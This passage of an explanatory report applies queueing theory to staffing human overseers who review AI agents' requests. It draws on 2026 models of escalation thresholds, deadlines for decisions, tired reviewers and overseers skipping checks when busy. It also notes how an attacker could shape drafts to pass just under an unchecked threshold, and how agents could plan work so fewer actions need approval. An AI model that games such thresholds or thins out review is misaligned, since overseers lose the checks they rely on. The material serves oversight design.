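The weights P(S > u) add up to the mean handling time, E[S]. Dividing them by E[S] turns them into a probability distribution, and a variable with that distribution is called S_e. The formula then becomes

m(t) = E[λ(t − S_e)] · E[S]

In words, the load is the mean handling time multiplied by an average of past arrival rates, and S_e determines how far back that average reaches. To picture S_e, pick one of the requests in hand at random when the arrival rate is steady. The time since its overseer opened it is S_e. Its mean is

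E[S_e] = E[S] × (1 + c²)/2

where c² again measures how much handling times vary. The same expression gave the average time left on a lone overseer's current request.

E[S_e] equals the mean handling time when handling times are exponential, and half the mean when every request takes the same time. For the earlier mixture of approvals and investigations, it is 15 minutes.

A common shortcut is to replace the arrival rate at time t with the rate at time t − E[S_e]. This turns PSA into lagged PSA and SIPP into lagged SIPP. The shift accounts for the delay between arrivals and load, but it overstates the peaks because the true load averages over many past arrival rates.

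### A daily wave of two-hour reviews

Suppose a pool reviews large code changes, with exponential handling times that average 2 hours. Requests average 20 an hour and follow a sine wave over 24 hours, with a peak of 35 an hour at 2 p.m. and a low of 5 at 2 a.m. PSA multiplies the current rate by 2 hours, which gives a load that swings by 30 erlangs either side of 40.

Eick, Massey and Whitt (1993), in *Mt/G/∞ queues with sinusoidal arrival rates*, worked out the true load for such waves. Exponential handling times allow a short derivation, because the number in hand rises with arrivals and falls with completions:

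m′(t) = λ(t) − μ · m(t)

If λ(t) is a sine wave, m(t) is one too. With ω = 2π/24 per hour and γ = ωE[S], solving the equation gives

lag of the peak = arctan(γ)/ω

swing of the load = PSA's swing × 1/√(1 + γ²)

For two-hour reviews, γ is 0.524. The load therefore peaks 1.8 hours after the requests do, at about 3:50 p.m., and its swing is 11% smaller, at 26.6 erlangs instead of 30. The load peaks at 67 erlangs, while PSA predicts 70.

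The table compares this with shorter handling times, in each case with enough requests for PSA to give 40 erlangs plus or minus 30.

| Mean handling time | Lag of the peak | True swing | Largest error of PSA | Largest error of lagged PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 30.0 erlangs | 0.8 erlangs | under 0.1 |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 29.7 erlangs | 3.9 erlangs | 0.3 |
| 2 hours | 1.8 hours | 26.6 erlangs | 13.9 erlangs | 3.6 |

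An operator could ignore the lag for 6-minute approvals when demand varies this smoothly through the day. For two-hour reviews, PSA is least accurate when the load is rising or falling and nearly right at the peak. The true load is 40 erlangs at both 9:50 a.m. and 9:50 p.m., but PSA gives 54 in the morning and 26 in the evening.

### Staffing to the moving load

The square-root rule carries over with m(t) in place of the constant load:

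N(t) = m(t) + β√m(t)

With β = 1, the pool needs 47 overseers at both 9:50 a.m. and 9:50 p.m. PSA with the same margin would put 62 on duty in the morning but only 32 in the evening, when an average of 40 reviews are in progress.

The rule works because, with unlimited overseers, the number of requests being handled follows a Poisson distribution even as its mean, m(t), changes. A more careful version, the modified-offered-load approximation, puts m(t) into Erlang C or Erlang A as if it were a constant load. Both versions assume that the finite pool behaves much like an unlimited one, so they lose accuracy if the pool is often overloaded and requests stay in the queue until someone answers them.

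Jennings and colleagues (1996), in *Server Staffing to Meet Time-Varying Demand*, checked the infinite-server method against exact numerical solutions of a queue without abandonment and found it effective at keeping the share of delayed requests close to a target all day.

Feldman, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2008), in *Staffing of Time-Varying Queues to Achieve Time-Stable Performance*, extended the test to customers who hang up. Their program simulates a day 5,000 times, adjusts the staffing at each moment to bring the share of customers who wait closer to a target, and repeats until the staffing levels stop changing. Their first example was deliberately hard, with one-hour handling times and demand that cycled every 6.3 hours. For nine targets from 10% to 90%, the share who waited stayed close to the target throughout. The program's staffing levels also matched the square-root rule with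 m(t), while PSA did poorly in this example.

The same team then simulated the financial-services center, with its 6-minute calls. PSA's staffing looked almost the same on a graph as the program's, but between 4 and 6 a.m., when calls were increasing rapidly, the share of callers who had to wait fell well below the target. Lagged PSA fixed most of this. A six-minute lag can therefore matter during a steep morning rise, although it makes almost no difference on a smooth daily wave. At the start and end of the day, even the program missed its targets, because the load was so small that adding or removing one person changed the result a lot.

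The shortcuts become less accurate as handling times get longer. Green and colleagues compared them for an average load of 100 erlangs, with a daily wave that rises 50 above that average. When handling times were 3 minutes, PSA was accurate enough. At 30 minutes, it was wrong by up to three people, and lagged PSA removed the error. At 5 hours, even lagged PSA was inadequate, because it put the peak at 150 erlangs when the true peak was about 142. Few kinds of agent request are likely to take an overseer five hours, so lagged SIPP should be good enough for most pools. In *Using Queueing Theory to Increase the Effectiveness of Emergency Department Provider Staffing*, Green, Soares and colleagues applied lagged SIPP to an urban emergency department to reduce the number of patients who leave without being seen.

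### Opening, closing and shifts

A simple lag fails at opening time. Suppose reviews arrive at a steady 20 an hour, but only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Lagged PSA uses the arrival rate from two hours earlier, so it puts nobody on duty until 10. PSA staffs for the full 40 erlangs from the first minute. The integral for m(t) gives 16 erlangs at 9 a.m., 25 at 10 and 35 at noon. It also gives about 40 reviews in progress at 6 p.m., 15 of which are still unfinished at 8. *An improved heuristic for staffing telephone call centers with limited operating hours* (2003) adapts SIPP to operations that close at night.

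People also work in shifts, so N(t) can't follow the load exactly. In the earlier example of a round-the-clock wave of reviews, with β = 1, the pool would need about 1,120 hours of work a day if the number on duty could change at any moment. With three eight-hour shifts that start at 8 a.m., 4 p.m. and midnight, each staffed for its own peak, it needs 75, 75 and 33 overseers, or 1,464 hours, which is about 30% more. Overlapping shifts would recover some of the difference, as would giving overseers other work they can drop when requests pick up.

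Green and colleagues warn that staffing a long shift for its average load leaves the team short at the peak, even though it looks cheaper. A backlog then builds up, as it did with the fixed staff of 180.

### Agents that run all night

Many agents will keep working after their overseers go home. In the running example, 200 agents together send 40 requests an hour, and each request takes 6 minutes to answer. If the overseers work from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., the backlog at 8 a.m. depends on what an agent does while it waits for an answer.

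An agent that stops to wait for an answer can leave only one request overnight. If agents ask at random, once every five hours of work on average, 94% of them have stopped by morning. The overseers find 188 requests, and the agents have lost two-thirds of the night's working hours. Agents that move on to another task keep asking and leave 560 requests.

| Overseers on the day shift | Time to clear 188 requests, agents stop | Time to clear 560 requests, agents move on |
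|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8 hours | Never |
| 10 | 2.4 hours | 9.3 hours |
| 20 | 1.1 hours | 3.5 hours |

These estimates treat arrivals and completions as steady flows and ignore random variation. The right-hand column starts with "never" because agents that move on create 96 hours of work a day whether or not anyone is on duty. A ten-hour day therefore needs at least ten overseers, and with exactly ten the queue clears shortly before they leave. Keeping five overseers on duty around the clock would take 120 staff hours a day, compared with 100 for those ten, but nearly every request would get an answer within minutes.

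If agents stop while they wait for help, one overseer working at night can keep up to 50 of them working by completing 10 requests an hour. Over the 14-hour night, that saves about 465 hours of agent time, or 33 for each hour the overseer works. The second, third and fourth overseers each save the same amount, while a fifth mainly shortens the waits caused by random arrivals. If night work costs 50% more than day work, night cover pays for itself once an hour of an agent's time is worth more than about 1/22 of an overseer's daytime hour. That threshold is low for work that someone needs in the morning, but if nobody needs the work for days, the agents can wait.

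Small fleets gain less from a night overseer. With 20 agents, the overseer is busy at most 40% of the time and saves at most 13 agent-hours per hour. An operator with a fleet this small might do better to share a night team with other operators, if the overseers can learn enough about each operator's agents to judge their requests.

### Choosing when agents ask

An operator can choose when agents start their jobs, whereas a call center can't choose when people call. Suppose the time until a long job's first question is exponentially distributed with a mean of five hours. A job that starts at 4 p.m. then has a 67% chance of running past 6 p.m. without having asked that question. Starting at 8 a.m. lowers the chance to 14%. The operator can therefore start unfamiliar jobs in the morning and leave routine ones, which rarely need help, for the night. An agent could also draft its plan in the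 afternoon so that it can ask any questions it foresees before the overseers leave.

A formula similar to the one for m(t) helps with this scheduling. If D is the time from the start of a job to its question, and each job asks one question, the request rate at time t is the start rate at time t − D, averaged over the distribution of D. An operator who knows roughly how D is distributed can work out when the questions will arrive, and then use m(t) to see when they will occupy the overseers. Staggering start times prevents surges and also keeps the morning's first questions from adding to the overnight backlog.

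Long reviews need an earlier deadline than short approvals. If handling times are exponential, a review that takes 2 hours on average has a 37% chance of running past 6 p.m. when opened at 4. An approval that takes 6 minutes on average has less than a 1% chance of doing so when opened at 5:30. Overseers are more likely to finish on time if they get the reviews by early afternoon and the end of the day is kept for approvals.

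## Models and simulations built for AI agents' requests

Call-center formulas take the number of requests as given, because customers decide when to call. With AI agents, the operator writes the rule for when an agent must ask, so the request rate is partly a design choice. The formulas also treat a request as finished once an overseer has answered it, even if the answer is wrong. Several models from 2026 change one or both of these assumptions. Their results come from equations and simulations, not measurements of real overseers, and depend on how the researchers assumed people behave. An earlier robotics paper, *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), addressed part of the problem by studying how to allocate a few people's help among many robots.

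### Deadlines for a decision

Besanson's *SARC* (2026) applies Erlang C to agents' requests. SARC is a design for software that checks an agent's actions against rules, some of which send the action to a person. Besanson compares the mean wait for that person with the action's "reversibility window", the time within which someone can still undo it without the cost growing. If the wait is longer than the window, the operator has to add overseers, make agents ask earlier or block that kind of action. When no overseer can respond within the window, the software denies the action.

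In Besanson's example, agents place purchase orders, and any order of €50,000 or more waits for a manager's decision before it goes out. If the manager hasn't decided within 600 seconds, the software denies the order.

A mean wait shorter than the window is too weak a test for such a deadline. The team of five from the running example passes it, with a mean wait of 3.3 minutes against a window of 10. But a decision takes another 6 minutes on average, and both times vary, so under Erlang C about 36% of requests would still have no decision after ten minutes. In the pool of 50 with 40 erlangs, the mean wait is only 3 seconds, yet 19% would miss the deadline because handling alone often takes that long. Adding overseers wouldn't shorten handling, so the operator needs quicker reviews or a longer window, and a target for the share of requests decided in time.

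Besanson evaluated SARC on a synthetic purchasing task and says the results don't estimate how it would perform in a real deployment.

### The threshold for asking

Besanson argues that an operator can't set the rule for when agents ask for help separately from staffing, because the rule determines the request rate. An agent that knows the rules can also plan its work so that it proposes fewer actions that need approval. Besanson suggests that halving requests this way can help an overloaded team more than hiring.

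In the running example, halving the team's 40 requests an hour cuts the mean wait from 3.3 minutes to 7 seconds, assuming the remaining requests take no longer to answer than before. The operator would need three more overseers to get the wait that low by hiring instead.

The rule for when agents ask for help can change the number of requests a lot. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. A language model then labeled the actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. If the agent asked about every action not labeled safe, it would make 80 requests under the cautious reviewer's standard and 38 under the pragmatic one's. The gap would probably be smaller in an agent's ordinary work, where more actions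 are easy to judge.

The threshold can also move with the queue. In Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, software gives each task a risk score s between 0 and 1, then either decides the task itself or sends it to an overseer. Wang and Rachev show that it is best to send the task if

expected cost of a software error ≥ cost of a review + cost of one more request in the queue

The last factor is the extra delay that the request causes for others. This delay grows with the backlog, so a longer queue raises the threshold. If the software becomes less reliable, which Wang and Rachev call drift, errors do more harm and more requests arrive. The threshold then falls only if the added harm outweighs the extra congestion, which they assume it does.

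Their simulation has 10 tasks a minute and five overseers who can each complete 1.2 a minute, or 6 together. They give the total as 7.5, apparently by mistake. A review costs 2, and the expected cost of an error is 50s² normally and 100s² during drift. Applying the rule to these numbers, with an illustrative cost of 6 for one more request in the queue, gives the following thresholds.

| Cost of one more request in the queue | Normal threshold | Sent per minute | Drift threshold | Sent per minute |
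|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 6.6 | 0.14 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 0.28 | 4.6 |

A rule that ignored congestion would therefore overload the team even when the software was working normally.

Wang and Rachev report an average cost of 26.05 for their best policy, 27.00 for one that adjusts to the queue but ignores drift, and 58.37 for a fixed threshold. Responding to drift lowers the average cost only slightly, but it reduces the rate of severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%.

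The comparison with a fixed threshold is less convincing. The paper describes the fixed-threshold policy as building up massive queues, but the policy's average queue was only 0.22 requests, which means it sent about one task in forty to an overseer. With a fixed threshold of 0.3 and the paper's stated parameters, Erlang C gives a cost of about 23 a minute: 12.5 for errors, 8.4 for reviews and 2.2 for delay. If the published costs are also per minute, as the other figures suggest, this is lower than the cost of all three policies. An optimal policy should never cost more than a fixed threshold, so the reported 55% saving is probably not a good guide to how much a moving threshold saves.

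Their capacity limit is more reliable because it only requires counting the work. Suppose safety rules require an overseer to see every task that scores above 0.3 normally and above 0.2 during drift. Overseers get 4.2 tasks a minute normally and 6.6 during drift, which occurs a fifth of the time. The average is 4.7 a minute, less than the 6 they can complete, so the queue stays stable even though it grows during drift. If the average were above 6, no choice of threshold could keep the queue stable without breaking the safety rules. The operator would need more overseers or fewer tasks.

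All of this assumes that overseers never make mistakes and work at the same speed however long the queue is.

### Less checking when the queue is long

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models overseers who decide how carefully to check. Software drafts a piece of work, and the overseer estimates the probability π that it contains an error. An error that gets through carries a penalty K. Checking removes the remaining risk at a rate κ per hour, so each further hour removes less risk than the one before. Each hour of the overseer's time also carries a penalty θ, because other work has to wait.

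When checking begins, it reduces the expected cost of errors at a rate of κKπ an hour. It is worth starting only if this is more than θ:

π > θ/(κK)

Below this threshold, the overseer passes the draft unchecked. Above it, the best checking time is

r = (1/κ) · ln(κKπ/θ)

A check of that length lowers a draft's risk to θ/(κK), so every checked draft is left with a risk equal to the threshold. A busier queue raises θ, so more drafts go through unchecked and the checked ones keep more of their risk.

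θ itself depends on the queue, since longer checks create longer waits. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the value at which checking times and congestion are consistent. In their example, drafts arrive at the same rate in two workplaces, but one gets more risky drafts. These need more checking and more repairs, so θ is 1.32 there instead of 0.43, and the threshold is 33% instead of 11%. A draft with a 50% chance of an error gets 13 minutes of checking instead of 46.

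When the overseers in this model skip checks, they are making the best use of their time, given the costs. But Bartolucci and Vivo point out that busy periods often bring harder work too, in which case people check least when checking matters most. An attacker could also exploit a fixed threshold by making drafts look just safe enough to go through unchecked. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest random checks as one possible answer.

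They chose the values of κ and K for illustration, and the model includes no data on whether people trim their checks this way. If people do, handling times recorded in busy hours will come from hurried reviews, and a planner who puts those times into Erlang C will hire too few people for careful reviews.

### Overseers who tire

In Turan's simulation, overseers make more mistakes as they review more requests. Each one is perfectly reliable for the first 10, 25 or 50 reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

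Turan labeled the 125 actions by hand as safe (42), in need of approval (52) or to be blocked (31), and a language model scored the risk of those that simple rules couldn't settle. The scores were a weak guide to these hard cases. With an overseer who never tires, the policy with the lowest penalty was to ask about almost everything, partly because Turan set the penalty for letting through an action that should be blocked at 50 times that for a needless request. When overseers did tire, a larger number of dangerous actions got through if the agent asked about everything than if it asked about roughly two-thirds of the actions.

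| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if agents ask about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan calls this "a modeling result about a plausible model, not an empirical finding about real people". The decline follows from the assumed fatigue curve. A gentler curve, or one that let people recover during breaks, could move the best share toward 100%. The data are also limited, since one person labeled a small set of deliberately difficult actions. But real overseers make mistakes even when fresh, so the simulation may understate how many dangerous actions get through.

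Besides having agents ask less often, the operator can spread the reviews over more people. Suppose fatigue begins after 25 reviews and the dangerous actions are evenly spread among the 125. On Turan's curve, one overseer who reviews all 125 misses about 52% of the dangerous actions. Two overseers who split the work miss 23%, and five miss none. If requests arrived slowly enough that nobody ever waited, Erlang C would give no reason to hire a second person. An operator worried about fatigue therefore needs a limit on reviews per person as well as a target for waiting time.

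### When AI can relieve an overloaded team

An operator with too few overseers might have software draft the answers to agents' requests, so that overseers only check them. Bartolucci and Vivo work out when this kind of help can stop a queue from growing without limit.

Let τ_H be the mean time an overseer needs to answer a request without help. With a draft, the overseer spends a time r checking it. An error survives the check with probability p(r) and then takes a mean time μ_R to put right. The total human time for a drafted answer is

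τ_A = r + p(r) · μ_R

and drafting saves work only if

r + p(r) · μ_R < τ_H

A fast draft is therefore not enough, because checking and repairs count too. If λ requests arrive per hour for N overseers and the team is overloaded without help, the share x of requests that get a draft must also satisfy

x > (λτ_H − N)/(λ(τ_H − τ_A))

This critical share has to be below 1, which means that λτ_A must be less than N.

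Suppose five overseers get 60 requests an hour that take 6 minutes each, or 6 erlangs of work. If checking a draft takes 3 minutes, and one draft in ten has an error that later takes 15 minutes to fix, τ_A is 4.5 minutes. Drafting every answer would reduce the load to 4.5 erlangs, and the critical share is (6 − 5)/(6 − 4.5), or two-thirds. If each fix takes 25 minutes instead, τ_A is 5.5 minutes. Drafting still saves half a minute per request, but the load is 5.5 erlangs even if every answer is drafted, which is too much for five people.

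An operator could easily miss some of this work. If customers or another department fix the errors, τ_A looks smaller than it is, and the team may seem to have gained capacity when it has only moved the work elsewhere.

Drafting can also lengthen waits in a team that wasn't overloaded. Bartolucci and Vivo compare tasks done by hand, which take about an hour with little variation, with drafted tasks, which take 51 minutes on average. Most drafted tasks take only half an hour, but 15% need long repairs, so their times vary much more. With one overseer and one task arriving every two hours, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes without drafts and 42 minutes with them. At nine tasks every ten hours, drafts cut the mean wait from about 5 hours to 3. The mean waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour, when an overseer without drafts is busy 76% of the time.

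These waits apply to a single overseer. Bartolucci and Vivo treat a larger team as one very fast worker, which overstates the wait. For the team of five at 80% utilization with exponential handling times, this method gives a wait of 4.8 minutes, while Erlang C gives 3.3 minutes. For the pool of 50 at the same utilization, it gives 29 seconds, while Erlang C gives 3 seconds. The conditions for relieving an overloaded team are unaffected because they depend only on the average amount of work.

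### Supervision between requests

Some agents need attention even when they aren't asking for anything. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates software projects in which developers work with eight kinds of agent, five of which need supervision. Developers spend their time first on communicating with each other, then on monitoring agents, then on reviewing design proposals, and then on answering escalations. They write code in whatever time is left.

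Monitoring can add a lot to the offered load. If each of the 200 agents in the running example needed one minute of monitoring an hour, that would add 3.3 erlangs to the 4 erlangs of requests, and the team would need at least eight overseers instead of five. Improving the agents so that they ask less often wouldn't reduce the monitoring.

Herbold also assumes that unanswered escalations make agents perform worse. As the backlog grows, agents complete less work, introduce more bugs, and need help with a larger share of their tasks. The effect peaks when the backlog would take the whole team a full sprint (one fixed-length period of development) to clear. In the machine-repair model, a backlog limits its own growth because stopped agents send no requests. In Herbold's model, the slowdown also reduces requests, but the larger share of tasks needing help increases them, so a backlog could shrink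 or keep growing depending on which effect is stronger.

Herbold searched for the cheapest team in 432 scenarios that varied the agents' abilities, their prices and other factors. The agents' abilities mattered more than their prices, partly because better agents needed less supervision. At realistic development speeds, the cheapest teams still spent more on developers than on agents. The simulation advances one sprint at a time, so it can show whether a team has enough hours for its escalations, but not how many minutes an agent waits for an answer.

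## Experiments and field studies: do people work more slowly from a shared queue?

Every gain from merging calculated so far assumes that overseers work as fast from a shared queue as from their own, but they may work more slowly. An overseer with a personal queue has to answer every request in it, so working slowly only delays their own work. In a pool, an overseer who spends longer on one request leaves more of the others to colleagues. Psychologists call the tendency to put less effort into shared work social loafing, and researchers have looked for it at checkouts and in a hospital.

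### Checkout work, on screen and in a store

Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha (2018), in *Humans Are Not Machines*, had people act as cashiers in a simulated grocery store. There were 729 participants, 248 in a lab and the rest online, according to Scientific American's *The Science of Getting Through a Checkout Line Faster*. Each participant worked alongside three simulated cashiers. To serve a customer, the participant set five sliders to the prices of five items and submitted the cart. Customers arrived at random, one every 5.5 seconds on average, and either formed a single queue or joined the shortest of four. The researchers also varied how much of the queue participants could see and whether their pay rewarded speed.

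The single queue slowed people down. Among 113 online participants with flat pay and a visible queue, the median time per cart was 15% longer with a single queue (18.0 seconds) than with separate queues (15.6 seconds). Hiding the queue also slowed people down, although pay for performance could offset or reverse that effect.

*Replication Report for “Humans Are Not Machines”* (Long and Tong, 2023) describes two repeats of that online comparison, each with about 250 people. Neither reproduced the 15% difference or found a statistically significant one. Median times were 21.9 seconds with a single queue and 21.7 with separate queues in one repeat, and 24.2 and 24.6 in the other. The repeats paid participants $3 instead of $1.25, and participants were slower overall, which probably made the simulated queues longer. The original researchers would have preferred a repeat of the lab version, but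 Covid-19 restrictions prevented it.

Combined using the standard errors in the report, the two repeats show a slowdown of roughly zero, plus or minus 2.5 seconds. That range includes a slowdown of about 10%, so the repeats make a 15% effect look doubtful but don't rule out a smaller one.

In *Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time*, Wang and Zhou (2018) found that cashiers in a Shanghai supermarket worked more slowly when two checkouts shared a line than when each had its own. They observed the store for two days in June 2014. The two kinds of checkout alternated along the store, and managers assigned cashiers to checkouts at random each shift. Research assistants timed customers from video, and Wang and Zhou matched the times to 4,305 sales records.

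The average transaction took 80.1 seconds at the shared lines and 76.4 at the others, although customers bought similar baskets of goods. After adjusting for the basket, the cashier, the checkout and the hour, the gap was 6.9%. Cashiers work faster when a line is long, and the shared lines were slightly longer, so the gap was larger, at 10.7%, between lines of the same length. It was almost the same among cashiers who had worked at both kinds of line.

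The store paid a salary plus a bonus that depended on the number of transactions. A faster cashier at a shared line serves more of the customers and earns a bigger bonus, so the bonus should have made cashiers there work faster. Wang and Zhou conclude that the bonus was too small to outweigh social loafing.

That conclusion depends on how they timed the work. They counted service from the moment the previous customer left if another was already waiting. At that moment, a customer at the head of a shared line still has to walk to the free checkout, while one in a dedicated line may already have started to unload. This difference could explain part of the 10.7% gap, which is about eight seconds. An overseer's screen can show the next request at once, so that part of the slowdown would not apply to overseers. The data also cover only two days at one store.

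### Emergency physicians who got their own patients

In August 2008, an emergency department in northern California switched from a shared queue to personal ones. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, analyzed 231,081 visits there between 2007 and 2010. Before the change, patients waited in a common queue, and a nurse assigned a physician only when a bed opened. Afterwards, the nurse assigned a physician right after assessing the patient. Each physician also got six beds, two hallway gurneys and two designated nurses. A separate area for minor cases kept its shared queue throughout, so the researchers could use it as a comparison group.

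Their working paper estimated that the change shortened the average stay by 10%, or 32 minutes for a patient of medium severity. The published version reports a 17% reduction, or 39 minutes, and a 9% drop in the wait, or four minutes. Physicians received a flat rate for each shift, so they earned nothing extra by treating patients faster. The researchers also checked whether physicians had saved time by giving worse care, and found no sign of fewer X-rays, more hospital admissions or more deaths in the department.

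This is the largest effect in any of the field data, but it is weaker evidence about pools of overseers than it seems. Under both arrangements, nurses assigned physicians in a fixed rotation regardless of how busy each one was, so a patient could go to a busy physician while another was free. The department's old shared queue was therefore not a pool in the Erlang C sense, and it already lacked much of a pool's usual benefit.

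Length of stay is also a poor measure of how fast a physician works, because a physician treats several patients at once and a stay includes waiting for test results. Part of the improvement may have come from physicians chasing those results or freeing beds sooner. The department also changed several things at once: when it assigned physicians, who controlled the beds and nurses, and whether a physician's screen listed patients still in the waiting room.

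The comparison group, patients in the area for minor cases, is also imperfect. They stayed 96 minutes on average, compared with 248 in the main area. A change that affected only serious cases would distort the estimate, although staff told the researchers they knew of none.

These physicians work somewhat like an overseer who spends an afternoon investigating what an agent did to a database and asks other departments for information, while the cashiers work more like one who approves a purchase in two minutes.

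### Free-riding, ownership and feedback

People can free-ride only if slowing down gets them out of work, as it does at a shared checkout line. Wang and Zhou argue that it didn't in the emergency department, because the rotation gave physicians the same share of patients however fast they worked.

Song and colleagues looked for free-riding near the end of shifts. Physicians took no new patients in their last two hours, so they could leave people in the waiting room for the next physician by slowing down just before that cutoff. After the change, physicians' discharge rate rose by 0.05 patients an hour more in the two hours before the cutoff than in the two hours after it. That is one extra patient per 20 hours, which seems too little to explain much of a 10% drop in the average stay. In the published version, they instead attribute the drop to ownership, meaning that physicians felt responsible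 for particular patients and controlled the beds they needed.

Whether workers can see the queue also matters. Purdue University's *In the Queue* (2016) traces the checkout experiment to a pilot at the university's volleyball games, where the researchers switched ticket lines between one queue and several. The single queue was so long that ticket sellers could hardly see it, so the pilot couldn't separate the effect of sharing a queue from the effect of not seeing who was waiting.

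In *Queue Configurations and Operational Performance*, Song, Armony and Roels (2024) used two online experiments set in healthcare to try to separate the effect of knowing one's workload from that of feeling responsible for it. Participants with their own queue worked faster without a loss of quality, partly because they were less likely to underestimate how many patients they had. Feeling responsible for the patients still waiting slowed them down, perhaps by distracting them from the patient in front of them. When participants moved from their own queue to a shared one, they stayed fast and aware of their workload, but their feeling of responsibility faded. Working from a personal queue first might therefore be useful training for a shared one, if the habit lasts beyond an experiment.

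Overseers who hurry because agents are waiting may also slow down once merging has cut the mean wait from 3.3 minutes to 3 seconds. *Pooling Queues with Strategic Servers* (Armony, Roels and Song, 2021) models people who choose their own speed and care to varying degrees about how long their customers spend waiting and being served. In this model, most of the benefit of merging disappears, and customers usually spend almost the same total time with shared or separate queues. Separate queues are clearly better when people care so little about their customers that they work at high utilization, and care much more about service time than about waiting time.

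Judging court cases is probably the work in these studies most similar to approving an agent's actions. Wang and Zhou cite a 1986 study for the argument that judges with separate caseloads are more accountable and finish cases sooner. The estimated effect was not statistically significant.

### How large a slowdown cancels the gain

When an overseer works more slowly, an agent waits longer both for the requests ahead of it and for its own. A fair comparison of shared and separate queues therefore uses the total time from asking to getting an answer.

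For two people who each had their own queue, Wang and Zhou derive the break-even point. Let λ be the arrival rate at each queue, and suppose that after the merger both people work at a fraction d of their old speed μ. With exponential handling times, the mean total time is

separate queues: 1/(μ − λ)

one queue: dμ/((dμ + λ)(dμ − λ))

Setting the two equal and writing ρ for λ/μ gives d² − (1 − ρ)d − ρ² = 0, so

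d = (1 − ρ + √((1 − ρ)² + 4ρ²))/2

At 80% utilization, d is 0.906, so the merger stops saving time once requests take 10% longer. That threshold is 25% at 40% utilization and 5% at 90%. Merging helps little at very low utilization because there is hardly any queue to shorten, while at high utilization even a small slowdown uses up most of the spare capacity. With the 10.7% slowdown from the supermarket, Wang and Zhou find that merging two checkouts saves time only if utilization is between about 12% and 77%.

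Larger teams need Erlang C. The next table applies it to mergers at 80% utilization, with 6-minute requests and no change in staff.

| Merger | Total time before | Total time after, same speed | Slowdown that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two overseers who worked alone | 30 min | 16.7 min | 10% |
| Two teams of five | 9.3 min | 7.2 min | 8% |
| Ten teams of five | 9.3 min | 6.05 min | 19.5% |
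| Two teams of 50 | 6.05 min | 6.01 min | 0.8% |

Merging ten small teams would still save time under every slowdown reported for checkout work. The total time would be 6.6 minutes if requests took 6.9% longer and 7.7 minutes if they took 15% longer, compared with 9.3 minutes for separate teams. For two teams of five, merging would save time under one of the supermarket's two estimates and lose time under the other. Speed would not justify merging two teams of 50, though there could be other reasons to do it, such as letting them cover for each other when one gets a surge of requests.

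A slowdown matters more when operators merge teams to cut staff. A single pool of 42 overseers matched the mean wait of the ten separate teams, which had 50 in total. But a 6.9% slowdown raises the load from 40 erlangs to 42.7, which is more than 42 people can handle. With 43 people, the pool would barely keep up, and its mean wait would eventually exceed 20 minutes. Keeping the mean wait to 3.3 minutes would take 45 overseers, or 46 if the slowdown were 10.7%. The merger would then save four or five positions instead of eight.

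The largest pools are the most vulnerable to a slowdown because they run with the smallest share of spare capacity. A pool of 410 overseers with 400 erlangs of work is overloaded if requests take more than 2.5% longer. No study of the kind described here could reliably detect a slowdown that small, so an operator would have to measure it in its own pool before relying on such a small margin.

Merging queues can also do significant harm when customers see the queue and decide for themselves whether to join, and the harm can increase with the size of the system, as Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) prove. In some of their numerical examples, merging eliminated more than 95% of the total benefit to society. This would matter for agents that check the length of the queue before deciding whether to ask for help. A threshold like Wang and Rachev's, which is set to include the delay to others, guards against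 this harm.

### Keeping people accountable in a pool

If overseers slow down because they can't see the effect of their work, better feedback is the cheapest remedy. Software can show everyone how many agents are waiting, how long the oldest request has waited and how many requests each overseer has answered. The checkout experiment and the 2024 healthcare experiments both suggest that seeing the workload speeds people up.

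In *Cooperation in Queueing Systems*, Rosokha and Wei (2024) treat a shared queue as a repeated game in which each person is tempted to let the others do the work. They show that people can sustain high effort if they expect to work together for a long time. In that case, it may even help to limit what they know about the current state of the queue. In two lab experiments, effort rose with the expected length of the interaction. An operator could therefore keep the same people together on a shift instead of drawing a new mix each day.

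Paying overseers per request would be riskier. *Pooling Agents for Customer-Intensive Services* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) discusses services in which quality improves with time spent on each customer. Reviewing an agent's plan is surely one of these, and a bonus for volume would reward overseers who approve without reading. If an operator shows overseers how many requests they each handle, it should also show them how often their decisions turned out to be wrong.

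Overseers can own cases while sharing a queue. A pool can give each request to the first free overseer and keep that person's name on the case until it closes. New requests still get the full benefit of merging, because none of them has to wait for a particular overseer. This might also avoid the distraction found in the healthcare experiments, since overseers would own only the cases they had opened.

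Follow-up questions are harder to handle. If an agent's overseer is busy 80% of the time, a follow-up waits 4.8 minutes on average for that person to finish their current task, even if follow-ups go ahead of all new requests. If the pool instead lets any free overseer take over after two minutes, the mean wait falls to about 1.4 minutes, and 43% of follow-ups still reach the overseer who knows the case. The Dutch motoring association considered the same compromise for its regional call centers.

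Medium-sized teams are another option. The table shows different ways to divide the same 50 overseers and 40 erlangs of work into teams. Its last column shows how much slower people in a single pool of 50 would have to work for the smaller teams to answer equally fast.

| Arrangement | Mean wait | Total time | Slowdown at which one pool is no faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten teams of five | 3.3 min | 9.3 min | 19.5% |
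| Five teams of ten | 74 s | 7.2 min | 12% |
| Two teams of 25 | 15 s | 6.3 min | 3% |

Requests wait only 12 seconds longer with two teams of 25 than with the full pool, so the teams would need to work only slightly faster to make up the difference. But it is far from certain that they would, because the members of each team still share a queue. The supermarket's shared lines had only two cashiers each and the simulated store had four, so any slowdown from sharing may appear long before a team reaches 25. Smaller teams make sense where members can know one another's work or specialize in certain agents. Otherwise, a single pool with good feedback seems the better starting point.

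### Approving agents' actions

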